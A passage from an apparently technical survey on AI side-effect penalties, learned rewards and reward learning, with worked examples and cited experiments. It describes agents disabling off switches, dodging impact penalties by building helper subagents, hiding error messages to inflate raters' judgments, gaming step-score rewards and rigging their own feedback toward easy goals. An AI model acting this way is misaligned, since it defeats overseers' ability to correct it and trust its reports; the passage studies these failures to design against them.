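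The future-task reward fails too. Without a baseline, every first action leaves 40 possible goals, so every first action gets the same reward. If a baseline is added, any departure from it reduces the reward to zero, because no goal is then reachable from both the agent's history and the baseline history.

AUP has a related guarantee that depends on reversible moves. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, consider two states that an agent can travel between in at most $k$ steps each way. They prove that for any state-based reward between 0 and 1, the best attainable values from the two states differ by at most

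$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, this limit is 1 for the robot's walk, since the robot can walk back in one step. Smashing the vase can change an attainable value by up to 10. If the state records history, the robot can't return to its original state after walking either, so the theorem no longer limits the penalty for walking.

### Random goals over histories

AUP also loses track of the vase if its auxiliary goals are random scores for whole histories. This derivation is ours as well. Suppose each goal gives every complete history an independent score, drawn evenly between 0 and 1. An agent with $n$ histories left can attain the highest of $n$ random scores, which averages

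$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

A switched-off agent has one history left, so its average is $1/2$.

If the histories contain only observations of the robot's position and the vase, fewer histories are possible once the vase is broken. With three steps left, the robot can produce 20 different sequences of observations if the vase is whole and 8 if it is broken. If the histories also contain the robot's actions, it can produce $3^3 = 27$ sequences in both cases, because the histories include a command to smash the vase even when it is already broken.

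| First step | Observation histories left | Average best score | Action-observation histories left | Average best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 20 | 0.952 | 27 | 0.964 |
| Walk to the door | 20 | 0.952 | 27 | 0.964 |
| Smash the vase | 8 | 0.889 | 27 | 0.964 |
| Get switched off | 1 | 0.5 | 27 | 0.964 |

The last entry assumes that a switched-off robot keeps choosing commands, as in Turner's count of utility functions. If its record after shutdown contains only blanks, only one history remains possible, and the penalty can still detect a shutdown but not a broken vase.

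Equal averages don't make the penalty zero, because AUP takes the absolute difference for each goal separately. One goal may happen to favor walking and another standing still. If both actions leave $n$ histories, the average difference is

$$\frac{2n}{(n+1)(2n+1)}.$$

This is about 0.035 for both walking and smashing when $n = 27$. It shrinks roughly as $1/n$, so the penalty almost disappears in a long episode.

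When states record observation histories, the penalty still distinguishes smashing the vase from walking, but only weakly. With three steps left, the average penalty is 0.090 for smashing and 0.046 for walking, a ratio of about two, compared with ten in the original four-state example. With ten steps left, both penalties are below 0.001, while shutdown still changes the average best score by almost 0.5. A penalty weight large enough to protect the vase would therefore make the penalty for affecting a shutdown enormous.

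### Who chooses the coarse description?

These measures can work even if the robot keeps a complete log, because the designer can still measure lost options in terms of the four original states. Reaching "whole vase, robot at the window" then means reaching any history that ends in that state. Without discounting, smashing the vase puts two of the four groups of histories out of reach, while walking puts none.

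But the designer has to choose the groups. If they depend only on the robot's position, smashing the vase has no penalty. If they also depend on the position of every air molecule, almost every movement is irreversible. For relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states, or using human feedback to give some states more weight. Both suggestions add information about what matters to a measure that was meant to need little of it.

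Using random auxiliary rewards still requires choosing what counts as a state. In their 2019 experiments, Turner and colleagues gave each state of a small gridworld a random reward between 0 and 1, and five such reward functions were enough to prevent side effects. Their agents couldn't observe the time step, so an agent that walked away and came back was in the same state as before. If the state had included the time step, no state would have recurred.

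Five tests checked whether an agent would avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to somebody. AUP agents with a perfect model of the world passed all five, while an ordinary learning agent failed the first three. Relative reachability failed the switch and vase tests. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass if it used their baseline and penalized changes in both directions, so the results don't show that goals are better than states for measuring lost options.

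The future-task method had similar success on small grids. In the 2020 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, agents that calculated the reward exactly and used a baseline caused no side effects and didn't interfere with the sushi. On the largest grid, with three boxes and three coins, the exact method ran out of memory. An agent that used a neural network to estimate the reward from a sample of goal states averaged about one side effect per episode on that grid, compared with three for an agent without the reward. The sample came from states the agent had already visited. If those states had been full histories, the agent could not have reached any of them again after the next step.

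Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. They thought that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. A year later, Turner and colleagues adapted AUP to the game by using a neural network to produce the description. They trained the network on 100,000 frames from random exploration to compress each view of the game into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward.

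On four tasks, the penalty reduced side effects to about 28%, 39%, 63% and 75% of what the same learning algorithm caused without it. On three of the tasks, the agents earned at least as much reward as they did without the penalty. The side-effect score compared the final pattern of certain cells with the pattern that would have developed without the agent, so it was counterfactual-dependent but did not count damage that had disappeared by the end.

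A random function of the image worked much worse on most tasks, which suggests that the learned description mattered, though nobody knew what the number represented. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave worse results than using one, and Turner and colleagues couldn't explain why. Agents trained with a simpler penalty for any change from the starting state caused fewer side effects on two of the tasks where little moved by itself, but they earned less reward.

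### Why an agent might accept shutdown

AUP is a counterfactual-dependent objective, even though its penalty is a Markov reward in any one environment. Suppose the robot walks to the door, and the recorded events are the same whether its owner would have switched it off or left it alone had it stood still. The penalty is large if she would have switched it off, because walking preserved many options, but only 0.9 if she would have left it alone.

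Turner and colleagues use this dependence to make an agent easier to correct. In the hall, suppose the owner is about to switch the robot off, which would also stop the auxiliary rewards. If the robot stands still, it can gain nothing under either auxiliary reward. Blocking the switch would let it gain $9 + 8.1 = 17.1$ points, so blocking has a penalty of 17.1. If the owner isn't about to switch it off, the robot would lose the same amount by shutting itself down, so it has no reason to do that either.

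This works only because the formula penalizes gains as well as losses. A penalty for losses alone allows the robot to block the switch, since staying on increases what it can achieve. In a similar gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues used a baseline of inaction since the start and found that agents penalized only for decreases disabled the switch, while those penalized for any change did not. They warn that penalizing gains can also stop an agent from making useful changes.

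The comparison must also cover enough future steps. Suppose the owner will switch the robot off in two steps unless it disables the switch first. If the robot stands still for one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so it seems to have lost almost nothing. Turner and colleagues calculate a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch immediately, instead of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at the discount factor they used. Their agent without a model of the world disabled the switch. The agent that simulated several idle steps did not, which meant giving up its task.

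The result also depends on what happens to the auxiliary rewards after shutdown. If the owner switches the robot off and the vase stays whole, a reward for a whole vase could keep accumulating. Blocking the switch would then make no difference to that reward. Krakovna and colleagues note that their finding doesn't apply to a gridworld in which an interruption leaves the agent stuck in place and the episode continues.

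Chance makes the counterfactual harder to specify. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the vase alone on those occasions and avoid breaking it on the others. The agent can't determine from an average over both cases which one it is in. A simulator can replay the same random events without the agent's action, but it is unclear how to do this in the real world.

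### A helper outside the measure

AUP also relies on a further counterfactual, because $Q_i$ describes what the agent could achieve if it started pursuing an auxiliary goal that it never pursues. Armstrong showed that an agent could exploit this by building a subagent. In an online *Appendix* on how a subagent could become powerful, he describes a robot in a corridor lined with teleporters. The robot's task is to get a robot onto a blue button at the far end. The auxiliary reward is for reaching a red button, which requires teleporting.

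With a discount factor of 0.9, the red button is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$ to a robot that is two moves from a teleporter. The button is worth 0.81 when the robot is one move away, so the robot incurs a penalty for approaching a teleporter. A strong enough penalty makes the robot zigzag down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter.

Suppose the robot instead builds a second robot, a helper, next to itself. The first robot's fastest way to the red button is still the nearby teleporter, so the auxiliary value stays at 0.729 and building the helper has no penalty. The first robot then stands still forever, which has no penalty under stepwise inaction, while the helper walks to the teleporter and takes it to the blue button.

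The helper's program can protect the builder's score in more complicated worlds. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong programs the helper, roughly, to keep the builder's prospects unchanged if the builder pursues the auxiliary goal, and to act freely otherwise. The penalty is calculated as if the builder will pursue the auxiliary goal, but it never does. Rollouts have the same weakness unless they match what the builder actually does next.

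The penalty restricts the helper more if it compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. A companion summary, *Subagents and impact measures*, concludes that a helper still lets the agent become stronger than the penalty should allow, but not weaker. The agent may also be able to avoid the penalty without a helper. A robot that approaches a forbidden button normally becomes more able to press it, which incurs a penalty. If the robot first disables its own steering so that it can't turn towards the button, it can go past without a penalty.

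A complete history would show that the robot had built a helper, but an objective that penalized this would have to define "helper". Armstrong compares a simple helper to a boulder rolling past the red button. It makes little sense to ask what the boulder could have achieved if it had wanted to press the button, and the same question is hard to answer for a machine that can only go straight ahead.

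In the comments on the *Appendix*, one reader called the problem the main open challenge in measuring impact. The reader also pointed out that the robot in the example has an unusually powerful action, writing programs that respond to past events. Armstrong replied that this ability follows from letting the robot manipulate anything next to it. He doesn't show that every agent could build a helper without a penalty, and a large set of auxiliary goals would make that harder. But the helper's penalty only has to be lower than the penalty the agent would get for doing the work itself.

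One proposed repair is to use the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal. A helper that kept the builder from getting better at its task would then seem to defeat its own purpose. Armstrong described a way around this that uses a delay. If the builder finishes the helper on schedule, the helper makes both robots wait one turn. If the builder pauses and finishes one turn late, they don't wait. Continuing and pausing therefore have the same expected value, so continuing has no penalty. The repair also no longer protects things that the task doesn't need, since breaking a vase doesn't make a delivery robot worse at delivering parcels.

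### Measures without attainable values

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* extends AUP to agents that can't see the full state. In the 2025 version, let $m_i$ be the average value of auxiliary utility $i$ under the agent's belief before a step, and $m_i'$ its average under the agent's belief afterwards. With $k$ auxiliary utilities, the penalty is

$$\frac{|m_1 - m_1'| + \dots + |m_k - m_k'|}{k}.$$

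Suppose a robot is 80% sure that a whole vase stands behind it and knows that reversing would smash the vase. Reversing would lower the expected value of "there is a whole vase" from 0.8 to 0. If the only other measure is whether the off switch works, and that doesn't change, the penalty is 0.4.

Belief-based AUP compares features of the state before and after a step, so adding a log to the state makes no difference unless one of the features depends on the log. Despite its name, the method doesn't calculate what the agent could attain later, so a lost option counts only if the designer includes a feature for it, as Nayebi does for the off switch. The formula also covers only one step. It would miss a vase that falls off a conveyor belt three steps later, or a helper that waits before it acts, unless a feature reflects the danger in advance.

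*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps AUP's sum of absolute differences from a cautious action but replaces the attainable values with scores from any set of evaluators, such as smaller language models. The penalty then depends on whether the evaluators detect the damage rather than on whether states can recur.

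## Can a learned reward capture a preference about how things are done?

A learned reward can capture a preference about conduct only if it takes that conduct as input and the training data include cases where the preference made a difference. Common methods often fail to meet one of these conditions. Rewards learned from behaviour transfer best to new environments when they ignore actions. Rewards learned from comparisons usually add up separate scores for each step, and human raters can judge only the conduct they see.

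### Inferring a goal from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. A robot could learn where its owner wants parcels by watching her deliver them. The learner usually assumes that the reward depends on the state and the action, $r(s,a)$, and that the expert acts well according to that reward.

The difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace much of this ambiguity to *potential-based shaping*. Take any potential $\Phi$, a function of states like the one described earlier, and change the reward to

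$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gets a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential and a matching penalty for moving to a lower one. The extra terms cancel except at the start and end of a trajectory, so the best policy stays the same. Someone who doesn't know how the environment works can't be sure that any other added term will leave the best policy unchanged.

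Suppose a robot stands in a hall where going left leads to the door and going right leads to a cupboard. The true reward is 10 for being at the door, and the episode ends there or in the cupboard. If $\Phi$ is 10 at the door and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting, the shaped reward is 10 for going left and $10 + 0 - 10 = 0$ for being at the door. Both rewards give a total of 10 for going left and 0 for going right, so demonstrations in this hall fit both equally well.

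Suppose a builder then swaps the door and the cupboard. A robot following the true reward will now go right, to the door, but one that has learned the shaped reward as 10 for going left will go into the cupboard.

### The case for ignoring actions

A reward function that depends only on the state can't reward the robot for going left. Fu and colleagues prove that this restriction can solve the problem. Suppose that the true reward depends only on the state and that the learner finds a state-based reward that reproduces the expert's policy. The two rewards then differ only by a constant, so the learned one gives the right policy under any dynamics.

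The proof requires that chains of links connect all the states in the training environment, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. Fu and colleagues also prove a converse, that a learned reward must be state-based if it works under all dynamics.

The experiments changed the environment after training. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, and the way around the wall moved from left to right. Only the proposed method with a state-based reward reached the goal consistently. In another, two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" were disabled after it had learned to run. With the state-based reward, the ant learned to crawl on its hind legs and scored 130, compared with 316 when trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the healthy ant scored −59.

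The converse also assumes that the true reward is state-based. If the owner cares how the robot acts, her true reward depends on actions, and it would work in any environment if the learner could find it. The theorems therefore concern what a learner can work out from one environment, and they don't show that preferences about how the robot acts fail to transfer.

Adding history to the state (state augmentation) doesn't solve the problem, as our own short derivation shows. If every state contains the full history, each state can follow from only one earlier state. Links then connect only histories that differ in their last step, and the condition fails. In the hall example, if the state includes the robot's last move, a "state-based" reward can give 10 for having just gone left. This reward fits the demonstrations and again leads to the cupboard.

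### A line on the floor

An owner wants her robot to reach a door without crossing a line painted on the floor. The robot can go through a corridor, which takes three steps, or straight across the line, which takes one. While she demonstrates the task, a shelf blocks the line, so she always uses the corridor. Two rewards that explain her behaviour are:

| Reward | Corridor | Across the line |
|---|---|---|
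| 10 for reaching the door, −1 per step | 7 | 9 |
| The same, with −20 for crossing the line | 7 | −11 |

Only the corridor is open during the demonstrations, so both rewards fit them perfectly. When somebody removes the shelf, the first reward sends the robot across the line and the second doesn't. To tell the two rewards apart, the learner would need to see the owner take the corridor when the line was open.

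Even those demonstrations wouldn't help a learner restricted to a reward for each position. The robot is in a permitted place before it crosses and in another permitted place afterwards. Without discounting, the corridor beats the shortcut only if

$$R(\text{corridor square 1}) + R(\text{corridor square 2}) > 0.$$

At least one of the two squares must then have a positive reward. With no time limit, the robot does better by standing on that square forever than by going to the door. A reward defined on the step itself can penalise the crossing directly. A state-based reward can also penalise it if the designer adds a bit to the state that records whether the robot has crossed.

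A learner can sometimes discover such a bit without help. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer a reward machine, the finite memory described earlier, from an expert's behaviour alone. If the expert acts differently in the same state after two different histories, the machine's memory must distinguish those histories. For example, if a courier at the same desk files "vase broken" after one trip and "no damage" after another, her behaviour shows that her goal depends on what happened on the way.

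Shehab and colleagues prove that the learner never needs histories longer than $|S|\,u^2$ steps, where $|S|$ is the number of physical states and $u$ is an upper limit on the number of memory states. With ten places and two memory states, this is 40 steps. The learner must also know the environment and how the expert would act after each of these histories. Even then, it can recover the machine only up to *policy equivalence*, which means it cannot distinguish between machines that lead to the same behaviour. It therefore cannot learn a rule that never affected the expert's choices, like the rule about the line behind the shelf.

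### Learning from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't demonstrate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward $\hat r(o,a)$ for each observation and action, so that the clip with the higher total was more likely to win:

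$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r(o^1_t,\,a^1_t)}}{e^{\sum \hat r(o^1_t,\,a^1_t)} + e^{\sum \hat r(o^2_t,\,a^2_t)}}.$$

If one clip's total reward is 1 higher than another's, the predicted chance that people prefer it is about 73%. While the learner fits this reward, an agent trains on it and supplies new clips.

Agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Comparing clips was also much more informative than comparing single frames.

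The raters saw whole clips, but the learned reward scored each step separately, using the last four frames for Atari games. Christiano and colleagues noted that a reward could instead depend on the whole sequence of observations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) found that most later work still summed rewards over individual steps.

Some preferences can't be expressed as a sum of rewards for states and actions. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that must collect a key before it reaches a treasure. Suppose the agent starts at a base between the two. In one run it goes to the key, back to base, to the treasure and back to base. In another it visits the treasure first and then the key, again returning to base after each. Both runs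 contain the same four moves from the same places, so any such sum gives them the same total, but only the run that starts with the key deserves a reward. As with the expressivity theorems discussed earlier, the solution is to add memory, so that the reward can depend on what the agent has already done.

Early and colleagues gave the reward model a memory by using a recurrent neural network, which updates a hidden state after every step. They trained it on the total score of each run and compared it with a model that scored steps separately. On the task involving a key, the mean squared error of the predicted totals was 7.76 for the model without memory and 0.39 for their preferred model with memory. Agents trained on the learned reward also received the model's hidden state, and they performed nearly as well as agents given the true reward and the true hidden information. Agents that had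 the true reward but no record of the key did poorly.

A program produced the scores in these experiments, and a program is more consistent than a person. The preferred model tolerated noisy labels. At least 30% of them had to be swapped before it did as badly as the memoryless model did with none swapped. *Preference Transformer* (2023) used real human preferences. Its model gives each step a reward that depends on earlier steps and a weight for how much the step matters. Agents trained with this model learned navigation, locomotion and manipulation tasks. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes a wider shift in robotics towards reward models that read whole sequences.

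*RLAF* (2025) replaces the human rater with a finite automaton that tracks an agent's progress through subtasks and generates the comparisons. If the comparisons are consistent, the reward model is expressive enough and the agent explores sufficiently, the resulting policy is provably close to optimal for the history-based goal. But the designer has to write the automaton, so the method helps an agent learn a rule the designer already knows.

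Raters can also miss part of what an agent does. Christiano and colleagues removed the standard penalties for large torques (the turning forces in a robot's joints) from their robotics tasks because raters cannot see torques in a video. Torques are actions rather than states, which may also explain why Fu and colleagues' state-based reward did poorly on a running task with no change of environment. Agents trained with it scored 892, compared with 1,840 for a reward that included actions, though the gap was small on three other tasks.

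### Mistaking means for ends

People also judge a clip by where it seems to be leading. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, model a rater who scores a clip by summing its rewards and adding the *value* of its last state, which is the reward she expects afterwards. The learner assumes she counted only the rewards in the clip. If she always compares two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

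Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show how much harm this can do. We can picture it as a robot that waits in a depot for a parcel, carries it upstairs and delivers it. The wait averages 100 steps and gives no reward, the stairs take one step and give a reward of −1, and the delivery takes one step and gives a reward of 20. Working normally, the robot averages a reward of $(20-1)/102 \approx 0.19$ per step.

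Raters like clips that end with the robot on the stairs, because a delivery comes next. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 1 instead of −1 for being on the stairs. Working normally then earns $(20+1)/102 \approx 0.21$ per step, while standing on the stairs earns 1, so the robot stays on the stairs forever. Under the owner's true reward, this earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

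Marklund and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

The idea has also been applied to shutdown. If people want an agent to shut down, they will approve of steps towards shutdown. An agent that has learned to value those steps for their own sake may stay on so that it can keep taking them. It would then have a reason to avoid shutdown even though nobody taught it to value survival.

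The same confusion can be useful. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on a reward learned from 1,400 comparisons made by a program that knew the true reward. These agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward directly. They attributed this to the learned reward also crediting behaviour that usually comes before success, which makes learning easier. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble where highly rewarded states are hard to revisit and an agent can linger in a state that can lead to large rewards but gives little reward itself. Their theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, and they leave a more general one to future work.

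A designer could use potential-based shaping to reward progress safely. If the potential $\Phi$ is high on the stairs, the robot gets a bonus for arriving there. Standing still then adds $\gamma\Phi - \Phi$, which is zero or negative, so the robot gains nothing by waiting. Fu and colleagues' method includes a separate shaping term for this purpose. In a deterministic environment with a state-based true reward, the main term recovers the reward and the shaping term recovers the value, so the method separates ends from means. But it assumes that every end is a state. If the owner cares about the line on the floor for its own sake, the method cannot represent that preference.

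### Answers and reasoning steps

Reward models for language models usually score a complete response. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a reward model as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Each word or part of a word that the language model writes is an action, so the response is the full sequence of its actions. A function of this form could therefore express almost any preference about how the language model reaches its answer.

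In practice, training for reasoning often uses much less of the input. An *outcome reward* is typically 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A *process reward* also scores the steps in between. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as

$$R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x, z_1, \dots, z_t),$$

where $x$ is the question and $z_1, \dots, z_t$ are the reasoning steps so far. Each score can depend on all the earlier steps, so it can penalise a contradiction. According to *ConsensusBench* (2026), rewards for outcomes have become the dominant way to train reasoning.

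In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how outcome rewards affect a model's reasoning. They first trained models on examples with a fixed format. In the chess format, for example, a model lists candidate moves, estimates the chance of winning with each, and chooses one. They then continued training with a reward for only the final move or answer, or for correct intermediate claims as well. In the table, "consistent" means that the model chose the move it had rated most likely to win, or that its final answer to a maths problem matched its reasoning.

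| Task, model and measure | Examples only | Outcome reward | Outcome and process rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Qwen3-8B: correct | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Chess, Qwen3-8B: consistent | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
| Chess, R1-Distill-Llama-8B: correct | 21.5% | 54.1% | 54.5% |
| Chess, R1-Distill-Llama-8B: consistent | 97.8% | 31.2% | 98.5% |
| School maths, Qwen3-0.6B: correct | 44.6% | 76.0% | 76.3% |
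| School maths, Qwen3-0.6B: consistent | 82.1% | 62.1% | 88.9% |

An outcome reward gives two responses the same score if they end in the same answer, and the reasoning became less consistent as a result. After outcome training, the Llama model contradicted its own analysis in nearly 70% of chess positions. The process reward restored consistency without lowering accuracy. Some of this improvement is unsurprising, since the process reward favored some of the properties the tests measured. But when Kim and colleagues compared models of equal accuracy, three AI judges also preferred the reasoning of the process-trained models.

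A process reward can also miss what matters about the process. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on school maths. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched calculations in a reference solution. The model trained with this reward answered 63.7% of 1,319 test questions correctly, compared with 53.8% for the model trained with an outcome reward. But on a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the process-trained model's solutions were logically valid as a whole, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model. The paper's summary says that process rewards lead to more valid steps, but the results for this sample don't support that. A mixture of 90% process and 10% outcome reward led to 60% valid solutions and 61.1% correct answers. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense, because a model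 can earn reward for matching calculations and still contradict itself between them.

Adding up step scores also lets many good steps outweigh a bad one. A solution with five steps that score 0.9 and one wrong step that scores 0.1 totals 4.6, while a correct solution with two steps that score 0.9 totals only 1.8. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on such sums learned to write high-scoring "thinking" steps without solving the problem, and training collapsed early. MONA avoids this kind of incentive by not letting later rewards influence earlier steps.

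Cheng and colleagues instead scored each solution by its worst step. In the example, the long solution scores 0.1 and the short one 0.9. This let process rewards match the results of outcome rewards in about 30% of the training steps. Taking the minimum is also a natural way to express a rule such as "never cross the line", because later good conduct can't make up for a violation.

Other researchers combine the two kinds of reward more cautiously. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, use step scores only to choose training examples, keeping correct answers with well-supported reasoning and wrong answers with poorly supported reasoning. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares step scores only among responses with the same outcome, so that fluent reasoning can't make up for a wrong answer.

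Outcome rewards can also improve how well a model judges process. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models were rewarded only for their final judgment of someone else's solution, but they also got better at finding its first wrong step. On records of agents at work, three small models became 2.5 to 5.4 points more accurate at this. The gains were larger in maths, where judging an answer usually requires checking each step. An agent, by contrast, may fail because it left something out, so no step is clearly wrong. Agent tasks are therefore harder, but they are more relevant to preferences about conduct, since an agent can finish a task correctly after doing something its owner would never have allowed.

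### What the raters can't see

A reward for whole histories still depends on what the raters saw. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses raters who see only part of what happened. Each rater forms a belief about what actually happened and judges the run by its expected value under that belief. Ordinary training ignores this and treats the rater's judgments as if she had seen everything. The result is an observation-history objective defined over the rater's observations instead of the agent's.

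In one example, an agent can install software and hide error messages, and the rater reads only a log. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the rater doesn't know whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with an error message −5, a hidden failure −6 and skipping the installation 0. Installation succeeds half the time, and a success looks the same in the log whether or not errors are hidden. When the log is empty, the rater thinks a hidden failure and a skipped installation are equally likely, so she values the run at −3.

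| Agent's policy | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −3 |

The agent learns to hide errors, although the rater dislikes hidden failures more than visible ones. Hiding an error gets it a better rating unless the rater thinks that at least five in six empty logs mean a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the agent improves its rating by making the rater overestimate its work.

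A rater who is too suspicious causes the opposite problem. If a successful installation normally leaves no message and she assumes the agent did nothing, the agent may produce long logs she doesn't want to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification* and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next. They prove that when each state always produces the same observation, a policy that is best only by the learned objective shows at least one of these faults relative to a policy that is best only by the true one.

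One response is to model what the rater believes and correct for it. In four tests with simulated raters, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training with this correction found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings didn't contain enough information to determine the right reward.

The missing information concerns the conduct that the owner cares about. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the ratings determine only an average value for the two cases. A reward that strongly favours success with hidden errors fits the ratings as well as the true reward does, and more ratings of the same logs can't rule it out. Lang and colleagues suggest adding some expensive ratings based on full observations, or letting raters query the model about what happened, which would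 require a reliable way to extract the model's information.

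## When does a reward learner gain a reason to steer its own teaching?

A reward learner gains a reason to steer its own teaching when its score depends on the feedback it receives and its actions can change which goal that feedback supports. It can then score higher by steering the feedback toward an easy goal than by doing well at a hard one. This reason disappears if the true reward is a fixed fact about the world and the feedback is only evidence about it. But an agent that treats feedback as evidence may ignore that feedback if its model of the evidence is wrong.

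### Picking the easiest answer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its reward function and pursues it at the same time. They define a *learning process* $\rho$ as a rule that takes a complete history $h$, including the agent's actions, and gives a probability for each possible reward function $R$. The agent maximises the expected value of

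$$R^{\rho}(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h).$$

This is an action-observation-history objective in which the history determines both how well the agent performed according to each reward function and which reward function counts.

In the paper's example, a child asks one parent for career advice and adopts whatever goal the parent names. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The banker reward function is easy to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, while the doctor reward function gives 1. Asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both functions.

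| Question | Banker reward | Doctor reward | Goal the child adopts | Child's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | doctor | 1 |

Asking the father earns one more point under either reward function, but the child still asks the mother because her answer is easier to satisfy.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment $\mu$ alone determines the probabilities of the reward functions, and the history only helps the agent work out which environment it is in:

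$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

A process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy can't change the average reward function it expects to end up with, from any point in the history onwards. Otherwise it is *riggable*. The child's process can be any of these, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

| Belief about the parents | Average goal after asking the mother | Average goal after asking the father | Type |
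|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | half banker, half doctor | half banker, half doctor | uninfluenceable |
| Each answer is a separate coin toss | half banker, half doctor | half banker, half doctor | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | banker | doctor | riggable |

In the middle row, the parents may disagree, and then the child's choice of question decides the goal. The rule $\rho$ is the same in all three rows, so a designer can't tell from the formula for $R^\rho$ alone whether a process is riggable.

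Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The same reasoning applies in statistics, where an investigator can't expect an experiment to shift her beliefs in a direction she has chosen, because the average of her possible later beliefs equals her present belief. They also prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does what the child did, which was to pick a policy certain to do worse than another under every reward function it might learn. If a process is riggable, some way of reassigning reward functions to the feedback will make the agent pick such a policy.

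Unriggable learning still allows manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each goal still has a 50% chance of being chosen, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

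As a partial converse, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, over a larger set of possible environments, with the same average rewards and best policy. The chess player's process has such a counterpart, and its best policy also loses on purpose. The counterparts can involve odd goals. For the child whose parents toss coins, one such goal is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. Uninfluenceable learning stops an agent from choosing its goal, but it doesn't ensure that the environment determines the goal people intended.

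### What the envelope would have said

A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual. Suppose the designer tells an agent to maximise whatever reward function somebody puts in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can put in one it wrote itself. If the designer instead specifies the reward function the envelope *would* have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing its own. The counterfactual version of the wristband robot worked the same way.

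Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid with money, a stethoscope and two parents. The agent loses 0.1 with every step. The counterfactual agent's goal is whatever the mother would say if asked, and "true score" below is measured against that goal.

| Situation | Standard agent | Its own score | Its true score | Counterfactual agent | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | takes the money | 9.9 |
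| Both will say "doctor" | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Each answer is a coin toss | asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | asks the mother | 5.0 |

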